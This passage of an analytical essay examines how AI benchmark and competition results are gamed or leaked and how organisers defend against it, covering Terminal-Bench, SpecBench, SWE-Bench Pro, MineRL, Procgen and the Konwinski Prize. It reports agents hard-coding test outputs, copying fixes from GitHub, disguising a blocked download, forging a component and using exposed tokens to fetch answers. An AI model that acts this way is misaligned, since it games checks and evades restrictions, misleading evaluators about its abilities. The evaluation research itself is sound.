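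Two other results count against a simple link between high scores and gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark (2026)*, a test built to offer agents shortcuts, found exploit rates from zero to 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with no exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and exploited 0.9%. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* found no significant reward hacking after the developer removed leaked version history from whichever of its four benchmarks had it and ran its own models on the patched versions. The second result is weaker evidence because the developer was auditing its own models and had built its judge to detect only particular strategies.

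In the audits with even coverage, the evaluators also chose and ran the models themselves, so nobody was submitting an entry to win. These audits measure how often models game tasks unprompted. The Terminal-Bench cases of smuggled solutions and test files came from developers, who care about rank. Developers who cheat could easily be over-represented among the leaders even if models that game tasks unprompted are not, and no audit discussed here has measured cheating by developers at every rank.

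### A stable ranking after repairs

The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides what looks like the strongest evidence that leaderboard order can be trusted. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks and released corrected versions as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the order hardly changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means identical order.

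This result concerns defective tasks, some with overly specific instructions, some with verifiers that checked too little, and some with environments that had broken when outside software changed. Many of the repairs gave agents credit for work that the old version had wrongly marked as failed. Of the tokens that version 2.0 counted toward failed attempts at the changed tasks, 28.8% were used on work that version 2.1 accepts as solvable. If every agent fails a task because it is broken, repairing it raises most scores and leaves the ranking largely unchanged.

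Gaming, by contrast, helps only the entries that use it, and fixing unrelated defects may not remove it. Correcting an ambiguous instruction, for example, would not take away an agent's file of solutions. To test for gaming, Buchanan and colleagues would have had to remove the answers and rerun the suspect entries.

A high correlation can also hide a false winner. Spearman's formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> / (*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1))

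where *n* is the number of entries and *d* is the number of places each one moves. If the winner falls to fourteenth, it moves 13 places and 13 other entries each move up one, so Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> is 169 + 13 = 182. In a table of 30 entries, the correlation would still be 0.96. Among only 19 it would be 0.84, so the repairs clearly didn't cause a fall of that size. But on a long leaderboard the figure says little about first place, which is often the only place that matters to a reader choosing a model or an organiser awarding a prize.

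The same work suggests that surprising scores can have honest causes. With the same OpenAI model, replacing the Codex harness with Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by as much as 29.9 points, and allowing more time per task closed the gap. An honest difference between harnesses can therefore be three times as large as the correction to the gamed leader's score. Changing the time limits, as OB-1's developer did, could also raise a score substantially.

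### Why known cases cluster at the top

Auditors have good reasons to start with the top entries, whose scores influence purchases and attract publicity. But this focus alone can make gaming look concentrated there. For example, an auditor might examine all of the top ten entries on a 100-entry leaderboard but only a tenth of the rest, and recognise 90% of the gamed entries examined. If 10% of entries are gamed at every rank, the auditor will find, on average, 0.9 gamed entries in the top ten and 0.8 among the other 90. More than half of the known cases will come from the top ten, even though gaming is no more common there.

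Successful entries also give an auditor more passing attempts to check. Terminal-Bench's later rules call for a judge to examine every one, which is sensible for removing false credit. If 0.5% of passes were gamed at every rank, the entry with 344 passes would have an 82% chance of containing at least one gamed pass, compared with 45% for the entry with 121. Someone counting entries with evidence of gaming would then find nearly twice as many among the leaders.

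Publication bias adds to the effect, since an audit that discredits the first-placed entry makes news, while one that finds three gamed passes in nineteenth place may never be published. Deletions have the opposite effect, because once maintainers remove a gamed leader, anyone who later samples the public table will find less gaming at the top than there was when people relied on it.

None of this makes the Terminal-Bench findings false. If 10% of entries were gamed, independently of rank, all of the top three would be gamed in only one in a thousand leaderboards. If 50% were gamed, it would happen in one in eight. So the findings suggest that gaming was either concentrated at the top or very common throughout, and either would be a problem for anyone relying on the ranking. This calculation overstates the evidence if the three entries shared a developer or a harness, because one decision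 could then have affected several of them.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair audit would choose its sample before anyone looked for gaming. It could take the top and middle quarters of the leaderboard on a given date, including entries the maintainers later removed. Reviewers would read the same number of attempts at the same tasks from every entry, without knowing its name or rank. Cursor partly blinded its auditor by hiding whether each attempt had passed.

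Reviewers would need to inspect each agent's program and set-up files as well as its trajectories, because solutions encrypted inside the program, as in OB-1's case, may never appear in readable form in a trajectory. They should also plant known exploits in entries from the top and middle of the leaderboard to compare how many they catch in each group. Stronger agents may hide their gaming better, and a review that finds 90% of planted exploits in the middle but only 50% at the top would underestimate gaming more among the leaders.

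The small number of entries is a harder problem. If 10% of leading entries and 3% of those in the middle were gamed, an auditor would need about 190 entries from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had only 27 submissions in February 2026. If the rates were 50% and 5%, roughly a dozen entries from each group would be enough. Reading thousands more attempts from the same few entries helps less than it seems to, because attempts by one entry share a harness and often an exploit. Auditors would probably have to combine several leaderboards.

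Auditors would also have to decide which ranking to use. Someone choosing a model from a leaderboard wants to know how often the entries at the top of the published table are gamed. An organiser may want to know whether the most capable competitors game more. To find that out, auditors should close the shortcuts, run the entries again and group them by their new scores. They can't use the published ranking because gaming helped to create it, and an average entry that cheated its way to first place would be counted among the most capable.

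## Testing entries in environments they have not seen

An entry that earned its score honestly should keep most of it when run in an environment its developer has never seen. An organiser can hold back several different parts of an environment, and an entry may depend too heavily on any of them.

The smallest change an organiser can make is to the random seed, a number that determines a simulator's chance events, such as where obstacles appear. An organiser can also withhold some levels (new layouts under the same rules) or change how the world looks. A final can use games that nobody has practised, or move from the simulator to real machines. A final that differs more from the practice environment exposes more kinds of dependence on it, but honest entries also lose more points.

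| Withheld from competitors | Entries that should lose points | What can still carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Scripts that replay a memorised run | Knowledge of the usual layout |
| Levels | Policies fitted to particular layouts | Faults in the physics or the scoring |
| Appearance and labels | Policies tied to colours, or to hand-written rules about named items | Knowledge of the game's rules and rewards |
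| Whole games | Methods tuned to one game | Faults in software that all the games share |
| The physical world | Policies that need the simulator's physics or images | Faults in how the organiser counts points |

### Memorising an Atari game

Reinforcement learning researchers used to score most agents in the environment where the agents had trained. In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warned in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that agents can get misleadingly high scores by fitting the test itself, a problem known as *evaluation overfitting*. They proposed scoring agents on several environments drawn from a distribution. Competitors can then practise on as many environments from that distribution as they like without knowing which ones will be used for scoring.

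Atari games later became a standard test, and for years the usual software for running them was deterministic, so the same joystick moves always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) showed how a program called the Brute could exploit this. The Brute records which sequences of moves earned the most points, then replays and extends the best ones, all without interpreting the screen.

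After 50 million frames of play, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on the game Asterix, while the deep learning agent DQN averaged 3,501. But on Beam Rider, the Brute scored 1,132 points to DQN's 4,687. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* cites an earlier evaluation, under a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*, which make the game repeat the agent's previous move at random moments instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute fails under this small change because the game no longer follows the recorded script, while an agent that watches the screen has a chance to correct for the repeated move. If each move has a one in four chance of being replaced by the previous one, and no two consecutive moves in the script are the same, a script of 20 moves would play out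 as recorded in about one attempt in 315.

Sticky actions defeat a fixed script, but an agent can cope with this randomness and still have memorised the environments it trained in. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that adding randomness does not necessarily prevent or even reveal overfitting. Agents that all earned the best possible reward in training could perform very differently when tested.

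### A new obstacle course

The 2017 Learning to Run contest used a separate environment for its final. Competitors wrote controllers for the 18 leg muscles of a simulated human body that had ten seconds to run as far as possible over soft balls fixed to the ground. In the open stage, the organisers graded everyone on the same three random seeds, so teams could gradually fit their controllers to those three courses. Teams that scored at least 15 points could enter a play-off on an unknown course with ten balls instead of three. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) reports that each team had three submissions in the play-off and no access to the test environment.

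*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) also collects accounts from eight teams, which explain why the play-off was harder. In the open stage, all the obstacles came near the start, before the runner had picked up speed. The deepsense.ai team took advantage of this by joining two controllers. A cautious controller jumped over the three balls in roughly the first 200 of 1,000 time steps, then a 20% faster one, trained without obstacles, took over. This was the team's best entry in the open stage, but it relied on a clear track after the third ball. In the play-off, runners met obstacles at full speed, and a fall ended the run.

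The new course rewarded reliability. One competitor had a controller that could run about 37 metres, but kept training it to fall less often, even though it then covered only 26 metres. The runner-up used ten neural networks to propose actions and ten others to evaluate them. In the team's own tests, this cut falls from 25 to 4 in 100 runs and raised the average score from 32.1 to 39.3, while the best score barely changed.

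The organisers' paper gives the range of scores for both stages combined, −0.81 to 45.97, which doesn't show how far the leaders' ranks moved. It also reports a flaw that new obstacles could not reveal. The organisers meant to deduct points for straining the ligaments, to discourage running styles that would injure a person, but they mistakenly set the penalty too low. A controller that strained its joints therefore lost fewer points than they intended, wherever the obstacles were.

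Another team's agent began using large obstacles as stepping stones, which could work on any course with a large ball. I would call this gaming if the aim was to avoid obstacles, but not if it was to cross rough ground.

### From simulator to robots

The AI Driving Olympics of December 2018 reserved real robots for its final. Competitors wrote software to drive a small robot car along the right-hand lane of a model town. The five entrants who performed best in simulation then drove real robots in Montréal, with five runs each. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019) reported how many road tiles each finalist covered and ranked the finalists' simulated drives by performance.

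| Finalist | Approach | Place in simulation | Tiles on the robots | Place on the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Gao | Builds a map of the lane and follows it | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| SAIC Moscow | Reinforcement learning | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| JetBrains | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Jon Plante | Hand-written line detection | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Vincent Mai | Hand-written line detection | 5 | 9 | 3 |

Most runs covered three tiles or fewer. Both teams that used reinforcement learning lost two places, and both entrants who detected lane markings with hand-written rules gained two. This suggests that the learned controllers depended more on the simulator, but the evidence is weak. Wei Gao, the winner, covered 12 tiles in one run and would have come fourth without it. The hand-written programs also had problems. Mai found that the venue's lighting caused lane-detection errors and that settings tuned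 in simulation worked poorly on the real robot.

A final on real robots can only rerank the entries that qualify in simulation. The organisers had a lane-following program that had worked on the robots since 2016, but it did poorly in the simulator, so a competitor who submitted it might not have qualified. An organiser who cares mainly about performance on real robots should set a lenient cut-off in simulation, or reserve some places in the final for entries that have already worked on them.

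At first, the distance score in the contest's simulator was based on speed, whether or not the robot moved along the lane, and one learned policy got a high score by spinning in circles. Spinning would have earned little in the final because the judge counted tiles. Moving from simulation to real robots would not have prevented the exploit by itself, since a real robot can spin too.

### Retraining code in an altered Minecraft

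Teams in the MineRL contests submitted their training code so that the organisers could train agents from scratch in an environment withheld from the teams. The agents had to obtain a diamond in Minecraft and earned points for each step along the way, starting with 1 point for a log.

In the first round of the 2019 contest, teams submitted trained agents. In the second, 13 teams could submit training code, which the organisers ran for six days in a version of the game with unfamiliar textures and altered actions. Each run started from random weights and could use at most 8 million frames of play. Teams had received a different set of textures in advance to check whether their methods could adapt.

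Much hand-engineering continued despite the new textures. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, report that competitors put great effort into shaping the set of actions available to their agents, and that all nine leading teams reduced it in some way. New textures change how a tree looks, but they don't affect a decision to remove actions that human players rarely use. The rules prohibited hard-coded policies, but a committee had to read the code to find them, which took more hours than expected.

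The 2020 contest tried to make such engineering impossible. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that turned the inventory and the available actions into unlabeled lists of 64 numbers. Teams could no longer tell which numbers stood for crafting or for a wooden pickaxe, so they could not write rules about them. Many teams instead automatically grouped human players' recorded actions into clusters, a method that could work in other games too.

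The organisers concluded that the encoding had completely prevented teams from shaping actions by hand. But teams could still use some knowledge of Minecraft, because the reward for each step was public and the images were not encoded. Several teams used the rewards to divide the task into stages, with a separate policy for each.

The table lists teams with published scores in both rounds.

| Year | Team | First round | Second round |
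|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS | 5th, 29.62 | 1st, 61.61 |
| 2019 | mc_rl | 6th, 27.43 | 2nd, 42.41 |
| 2019 | I4DS | 7th, 23.96 | 3rd, 40.80 |
| 2019 | CraftRL | 4th, 33.15 | 4th, 23.81 |
| 2019 | UEFDRL | 8th, 21.70 | 5th, 17.90 |
| 2019 | TD240 | 9th, 17.12 | 6th, 15.19 |
| 2020 | cit-ec.de | 5th, 6.40 | 1st, 72.51 |
| 2020 | HelloWorld | 1st, 19.84 | 2nd, 39.55 |
| 2020 | michal_opanowicz | 3rd, 9.29 | 3rd, 13.29 |
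| 2020 | NoActionWasted | 2nd, 16.48 | 4th, 12.79 |
| 2020 | BeepBoop | 12th, 3.11 | 7th, 1.97 |

In both years, the team that had come fifth in the first round won the second. But these changes in rank are poor evidence about robustness, because teams kept improving their code between rounds. The 2020 winner also switched from a track that allowed learning only from recordings of human players to one that also allowed practice in the game.

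The three leaders of the first round in 2019 are missing from the top nine of the second. Milani and colleagues do not say whether the rules committee excluded them, they withdrew, or their code scored badly. To isolate the effect of a new environment, an organiser would have to test each team's unchanged first-round code in it before accepting improved versions.

Entrants can also submit a finished solution even when organisers retrain each entry. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, imagine a learning algorithm that treats every parameter of its final policy as a setting to be tuned beforehand, and so would appear to master the task immediately. The 2019 organisers deleted any file larger than 4 MB to keep out trained models, but a 4 MB file can hold about a million weights in a common format. Changing the textures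 and the encoding of actions is a useful second defence, because a policy trained on the old version may not work with the new inputs.

### Withholding whole games

The Procgen contest of 2020 used 16 public games and four that competitors never had access to. Software generates each game's levels, so the supply was almost unlimited. In the final, the organisers trained each team's code separately on each of the 20 games and tested the resulting agents on 1,000 random levels per game. One track allowed training on any number of levels, and the other allowed only 200 per game.

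Scores fell and the ranking changed under the limit. On a scale where 1 is roughly the highest possible score, the winning team, TRI, got 0.77 with unlimited levels and 0.61 with 200. João Schapke came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200, while the team MSRL rose from seventh with unlimited levels to second with 200. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) lists the ten finalists' ranks in both tracks, and the Spearman correlation calculated from those ranks is only 0.30. Teams could enter different code in each track, so the differences may not be due to the limit alone.

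Withheld games made up half the total score in the first and second rounds. In the final, the four withheld games made up only a fifth, because all 20 games had equal weight. A method that did badly on unfamiliar games could therefore compensate on the public ones, and the overall average used for the final ranking hides any such difference. The organizers could easily have published separate averages for public and withheld games.

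ARC-AGI-3 applies the same idea to general-purpose AI models. It is a set of small interactive games, some public and some withheld, in which an agent has to discover the rules by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Astra therefore ranks above Fable only if its adapted score counts.

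Adapting the setup is not gaming in itself. A model needs a harness to act, and a standard one may suit some models better than others. The 29.7-point gap is also no larger than the legitimate difference between harnesses that Buchanan and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench.

It would be gaming if the setup contained hints about particular withheld games, or if its developer had chosen it by scoring many versions on those games. An organiser can guard against both by requiring developers to submit their final setup before anyone selects the withheld games. Mixing the adapted and standard scores in a single table would still mislead readers, because the adapted score is more useful to someone who will use the model with that setup, and the standard score to someone who wants to know how well models cope with the same general tools.

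### Visible and withheld tests of the same program

In software tasks, the organiser can withhold tests instead of levels. SpecBench, which the company Weco AI published in May 2026, has 30 tasks, from writing a program that reads a data format to building an operating system kernel. While working, the agent can run the visible tests, each of which checks one feature, as often as it likes. Withheld tests then check whether the features work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the withheld tests.

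The clearest case came from an agent that had to write a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up answers there, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. The search procedure around the agent selected for the visible score, so it kept the table.

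Most of the gaps had more ordinary causes. In one database task, an agent passed every visible test but only 35% of the withheld ones, because it had written separate code for each type of query and the parts did not share information. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this agent was not deliberately hacking. The database still counts as a gamed entry, but an organiser should not punish it in the same way as the lookup table.

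Part of the gap also arises because the withheld tests are harder. Suppose an honest program handles each feature correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will pass 90% of tests that use one feature but only 73% of tests that use three, a gap of 17 points without any gaming. Zhao and colleagues respond that the withheld tests add no requirements beyond the specification. That makes them fair, but they can still be harder than the visible tests. A better baseline would be the gap for programs people wrote without trying to pass the visible tests.

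When the tests shown to the agent also included harder ones that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Exploits that carry over

SpecBench's gap would be zero for an agent that tampered with the software running both sets of tests and scored 100% on each.

Testing on new levels can help a gamed entry. Suppose an honest entry scores 80 on the practice levels and 65 on new ones, while an entry that exploits a fault in the simulator scores 95 on both. The gamed entry's lead grows from 15 points on the practice levels to 30 on the new ones.

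An organiser could change the part that the exploit relies on by running the finalists in a second simulator built on different physics software, or by scoring them with an independently written verifier. The AI Driving Olympics showed that honest entries may also fail when the change is large. A milder option is to vary friction, timing or gravity within a range that competitors know in advance, but this catches only exploits that need precise values. None of these measures replaces finding faults in the verifier before launch.

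### The cost in compute and noise

Retraining entries takes a lot of machine time. In the 2019 MineRL contest, 13 teams with five submissions each could have required 390 machine-days of training. The organisers had fixed the training time and the hardware, so they could not use faster machines, and the results were late. Procgen's final required 1,200 training runs of up to two hours each, because ten teams' code had to be trained on 20 games, with three trials per game in each of two tracks. SpecBench involved no retraining, but its experiments cost $38,904 in model fees, or about $19 per run.

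Running fewer tests saves money but makes the ranking noisier. If an agent solves 60% of levels, its measured score has a standard error of about 15 percentage points on ten levels and 1.5 on 1,000. The closer the leaders are, the more tests are needed to separate them. In the Learning to Run play-off, ten simulations per entry were enough to separate the top three. The AI Driving Olympics used five runs per robot, which left the result largely to chance.

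Testing on more levels doesn't reduce the luck involved in training. Two runs of the same code can produce agents of different quality, and extra levels only make the measurement of each agent more precise. Procgen's organisers trained each finalist's code three times per track but ranked teams on the best of the three results. Because of the optimizer's curse, this rule favours code whose results vary more between runs. The organisers could have ranked teams on the average instead without using any more compute.

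## Keeping the answers out of reach

Withholding a task achieves little if an entry can get the answer some other way. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as letting in information about the prediction target that a modeller should not legitimately have. A model that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs should use a lesion's colour and outline, because they are evidence about the diagnosis. But Sculley and colleagues list a kind of leak in which someone has already drawn a circle around the worrying lesion. A model that relies on the circles would do well in the contest but be useless for a patient whom no doctor has examined.

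Competitors often exploit such clues without knowing it. Training strengthens any pattern that predicts the answer, whether it comes from the lesion or the ink, and the competitor sees only a better score.

### Winning by finding the original data

Other competitors exploit a leak on purpose. Kaufman and colleagues mention the controversy over Kaggle's IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge. Entrants received a map of who had listed whom as a contact on a social network, with random numbers in place of the names of about 1.1 million users. They had to estimate how likely each of 8,960 further links was to be real, when half were real and half invented. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) describe how they beat 118 other teams in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*.

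During the contest, entrants learned on its forum that the data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Narayanan and colleagues spent about a month downloading the contact lists of two million Flickr users, then had to match the contest's numbered users to Flickr users. They started with the users whom the most people had listed as contacts, because such users stay near the top in any large copy of the network. Of the 30 most popular users in the contest data, 27 were also among the 30 most popular in the team's copy. For each pair of popular users, the team measured how much the sets of people who had listed each one overlapped. The pattern of overlaps was similar in both copies, and the team identified ten users by comparing the two patterns by eye.

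Those ten were enough to identify many more users. If a numbered user and a Flickr user had links to many of the same identified people, they were probably the same person, and each new match helped the team find others. The first stage matched about 120,000 users, 99.3% of them correctly. The team could then look up most of the answers instead of predicting them. In the final entry, they looked up 57% of the test links directly. Another 18.7% involved users with several possible identities, all of which gave the same answer. The team used machine learning for the remaining 24.3%.

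The entry scored 0.981, the probability that it ranked a random real link above a random invented one. The runners-up scored 0.969 by prediction alone. The winners' own machine learning scored 0.953 on the full test, and even that was inflated because they had trained it partly on answers they had looked up. They therefore almost certainly would not have won without the lookup. Hiding part of the test until the end did not help, because the winners could look up the hidden links on Flickr just as easily.

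Once they had a clear lead, the three told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and remarked on its novelty. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that a ban on outside data would have been enough. The Netflix Prize required potential winners to hand over their code and describe their method, which would expose an entry that only looked up answers. But a team could train an otherwise ordinary model on looked-up test answers to gain the last fraction of a point, and hide this among a huge number of parameters.

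### Clues left in the files

Most of the leaks in Sculley and colleagues' survey of Kaggle contests came from the way organisers prepared the files. The radio telescope contest with the revealing timestamps also had a second, subtler leak. Its organisers had added artificial alien signals to real recordings and matched the average and spread of the numbers so that neither would reveal the signals. But the program that made the signals stored numbers with 16 bits, while the recordings used 32. The difference in rounding shifted the average and spread slightly, which was enough to tell the two apart.

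Shuffling can also leak information about the answers. In a contest on predicting how fast AI models run, the organisers shuffled two of the five sets of data with the same random seed, so the order of one set helped competitors predict the other. In an earthquake prediction contest, a few teams used a published research paper that described and graphed the test data. A competitor's model could pick up the rounding difference without anyone noticing, but the teams that used the graph did so deliberately.

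Kaufman and colleagues argue that careful data management, followed by a strict separation between what a model learns from and what it predicts, can prevent leakage. An organiser can also check for leakage before launch by testing whether file names, sizes, dates, order and number formats alone predict the answers better than guessing.

### Agents that fetch the answer

That check would miss an agent that finds the answer during the test. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can do this even if the files contain no clue.

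*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways answers leaked on SWE-Bench Pro, the set of software repair tasks. Agents could read official fixes in the version history, as Luo and colleagues also found, because their copies of the code included changes made after the date of the task. The older benchmark SWE-bench had leaked answers in the same way.

Because the projects are public, agents could still have found the solutions online if only the later history had been deleted. One leading model copied official solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The benchmark's maintainers removed the later history and cut every network connection except the one to the model. In one run, the block also stopped a download request that an agent had disguised as traffic to the model. Some agents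 that could no longer download a software component forged one instead. Their solutions passed on the machines where the agents had worked but failed on clean copies of the projects, which lacked the forged component.

Organisers sometimes give agents credentials that expose the answers. *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on collaborative projects, gave agents a private GitHub access token during development. The token also opened the repository containing all the questions and reference answers, and a few agents took them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, audits one model's 500 passes on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A judge model flagged 24 of them (4.8%). In one, the agent had accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token in the environment, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded the solution.

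CAISI found few successful lookups in its 2025 transcript reviews. On the 40 hacking puzzles of Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 got the solution from the internet and one in which o3 did. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice solved a task by reading a newer version of the code it was meant to fix. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install software the tasks required. It had also accidentally left the answer to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file, where agents found it.

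Looking up answers had become much more common by 2026, at least on some benchmarks. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the Cursor study that Luo and colleagues cited, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. When Jain reran the benchmark with the version history sealed and the internet restricted, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

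The second run also shows that subtracting every looked-up pass would be too harsh. If 63% of passes relied on lookup, they contributed about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points. Closing the shortcut lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model seems to have been capable of earning roughly three-quarters of those passes without lookup.

Restricting access also changed the rankings when Jain compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. The ranks in this table are derived from the published scores.

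| Model (effort setting) | Open access | Restricted access | Place, open | Place, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

The leader kept first place despite losing nine points, and Cursor's model dropped from the middle to last. Cursor sells a coding product and prefers its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in discrediting public ones. But a company is unlikely to invent a result that puts its own model last. The gaps also depend on the instructions. Jain saw more attempts to look up answers when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

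### The case for competitions

Sculley and colleagues propose a drastic rule that treats a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over the internet to a model. They want to measure whether a model can solve problems that are new to it. Many good test problems are hard to solve but easy to check, so a problem loses most of its value once the model has been exposed to the answer. When a model is trained on much of the internet, nobody can be sure what its training data included. Every major language model the Kaggle team tried contained detailed information about the contents of the platform's standard test datasets.

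Their case for competitions depends on timing rather than on Kaggle's organisers being unusually careful, and their own survey shows competent organisers leaking answers in contest after contest. Nobody can leak an answer that does not exist yet, and if a thousand teams face a new task at once, the organiser can compare them all before the task goes stale. They add that a large crowd of competitors finds any remaining leak quickly. That is plausible for leaks that many teams notice, but a team that finds one alone has a reason to keep quiet.

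Answers are most completely out of reach when not even the organiser knows them while the contest is open. CAFA 5 asked 1,625 teams to predict what certain proteins do. Biologists knew the proteins' sequences but had not yet determined their functions in the laboratory. After entries closed, the organisers waited months for researchers to publish new findings, then scored the predictions against those. This works only in fields that produce new answers independently of the contest, and the organiser cannot choose which answers will arrive.

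Where that isn't possible, an organiser can commission new problems. An international team of mathematicians wrote new problems for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, for example. This lets the organiser control difficulty and subject, but the answers exist from the start, so the writers have to keep them secret. A new problem can also resemble an old one closely enough for a memorised method to solve it.

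A third option is to collect the test data after the deadline. In one Kaggle contest, entrants built models to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the organisers scored the models on conversations that took place after entries closed.

All of these measures work better if competitors submit code and the organiser runs it on machines without network access. The entry then cannot fetch an answer, and the test data never leaves the organiser's servers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* bars internet access during evaluation and requires prize winners to publish their code. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a 2026 contest at Stanford for programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The organisers run these programs on recorded answers that they have never released.

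### The Konwinski Prize

The Konwinski Prize used tasks like those whose answers agents had been looking up, but it collected them after the entry deadline and ran entrants' code offline. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, wanted to know how SWE-bench's leaderboard would change if its test set weren't public. In December 2024, Konwinski (2024) offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to solve more than 90% of the tasks in a new version of the benchmark.

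Teams submitted their models and code to the K Prize through Kaggle. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reported that 616 teams had taken part by the time entries closed in March 2025. The organisers waited until then to start collecting the test, which consisted of new bug reports and requests from GitHub. The entries stayed frozen during the three months of collection.

Organisers can use a bug report as a test only after someone has fixed the bug, because they need the fix to know what correct behaviour is. The answer is therefore usually on GitHub by the time entries are scored. Freezing the entries ensures that no model trained on the fix, and cutting the network ensures that no agent downloads it. SWE-Bench Pro V2 cuts the network but does not freeze the entries. Its best entry solves 99.4% of the tasks, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have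 seen the public fixes in training.

Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the first round of the Konwinski Prize by solving 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. Leakage may not explain all of the gap between 7.5% and the much higher scores on public benchmarks, because the contest differed from them in other ways. Semafor reported that Konwinski limited the prize to open models, which excluded those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Entries had to run on hardware that Kaggle provided, and the new problems may also have been harder. To isolate the effect of leakage, the organisers would have had to test the same entries on the same hardware, using old and new problems of similar difficulty. The score also comes from open models available in early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

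### Wrong work that still passes

None of these designs fixes a verifier that accepts wrong work. CAISI's reviews include an example from CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through one particular known vulnerability and the verifier checks whether the attack had the required effect. One task asked for a specially written request to send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent it an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding, and the verifier awarded the point. CAISI was using a non-public version of the benchmark, with some tasks that nobody outside had seen. Keeping tasks secret doesn't prevent this, because the same flood of data would also bring down the server in a brand-new task.

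New tasks may have worse verifiers than old ones. SWE-Bench Pro was already widely used when its maintainers reviewed all 731 tasks and had to repair or discard 480 of them. Some tests required behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, and others were so weak that incomplete work passed. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. An organiser who collects tasks after the deadline has only weeks to find such faults, and cannot ask competitors for help without showing them the tasks.

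Some new tasks have no reliable verifier. In First Proof, mathematicians posted ten problems and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. AI models collectively solved at least six, but the organisers found some of the proposed solutions nearly impossible to check. In some cases they also couldn't tell how much a human mathematician had guided the model. They set up a more formal second round with additional controls.

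Sculley and colleagues make a good case that competitions can prevent leakage, but this is a narrower claim than the one in their title. Much of their evidence comes from Kaggle, where they worked. They are more credible on leaks because they openly list contests that failed, but they say little about verifiers for agents, since most of the contests they describe compare predictions with known answers.

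### What the protections cost

Sculley and colleagues accept that secure tests are harder to reproduce, but say that an evaluator who must choose between security and reproducibility should choose security. The loss is limited, because the organiser can publish the tasks after the contest and anyone can then rerun the frozen entries, which cannot have trained on the answers. Nobody can add a newer model to the same table on equal terms, since it may have trained on the published tasks. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because one year's tasks may be easier. Running last year's best entries on this year's tasks would show how much of a rise in scores comes from easier tasks.

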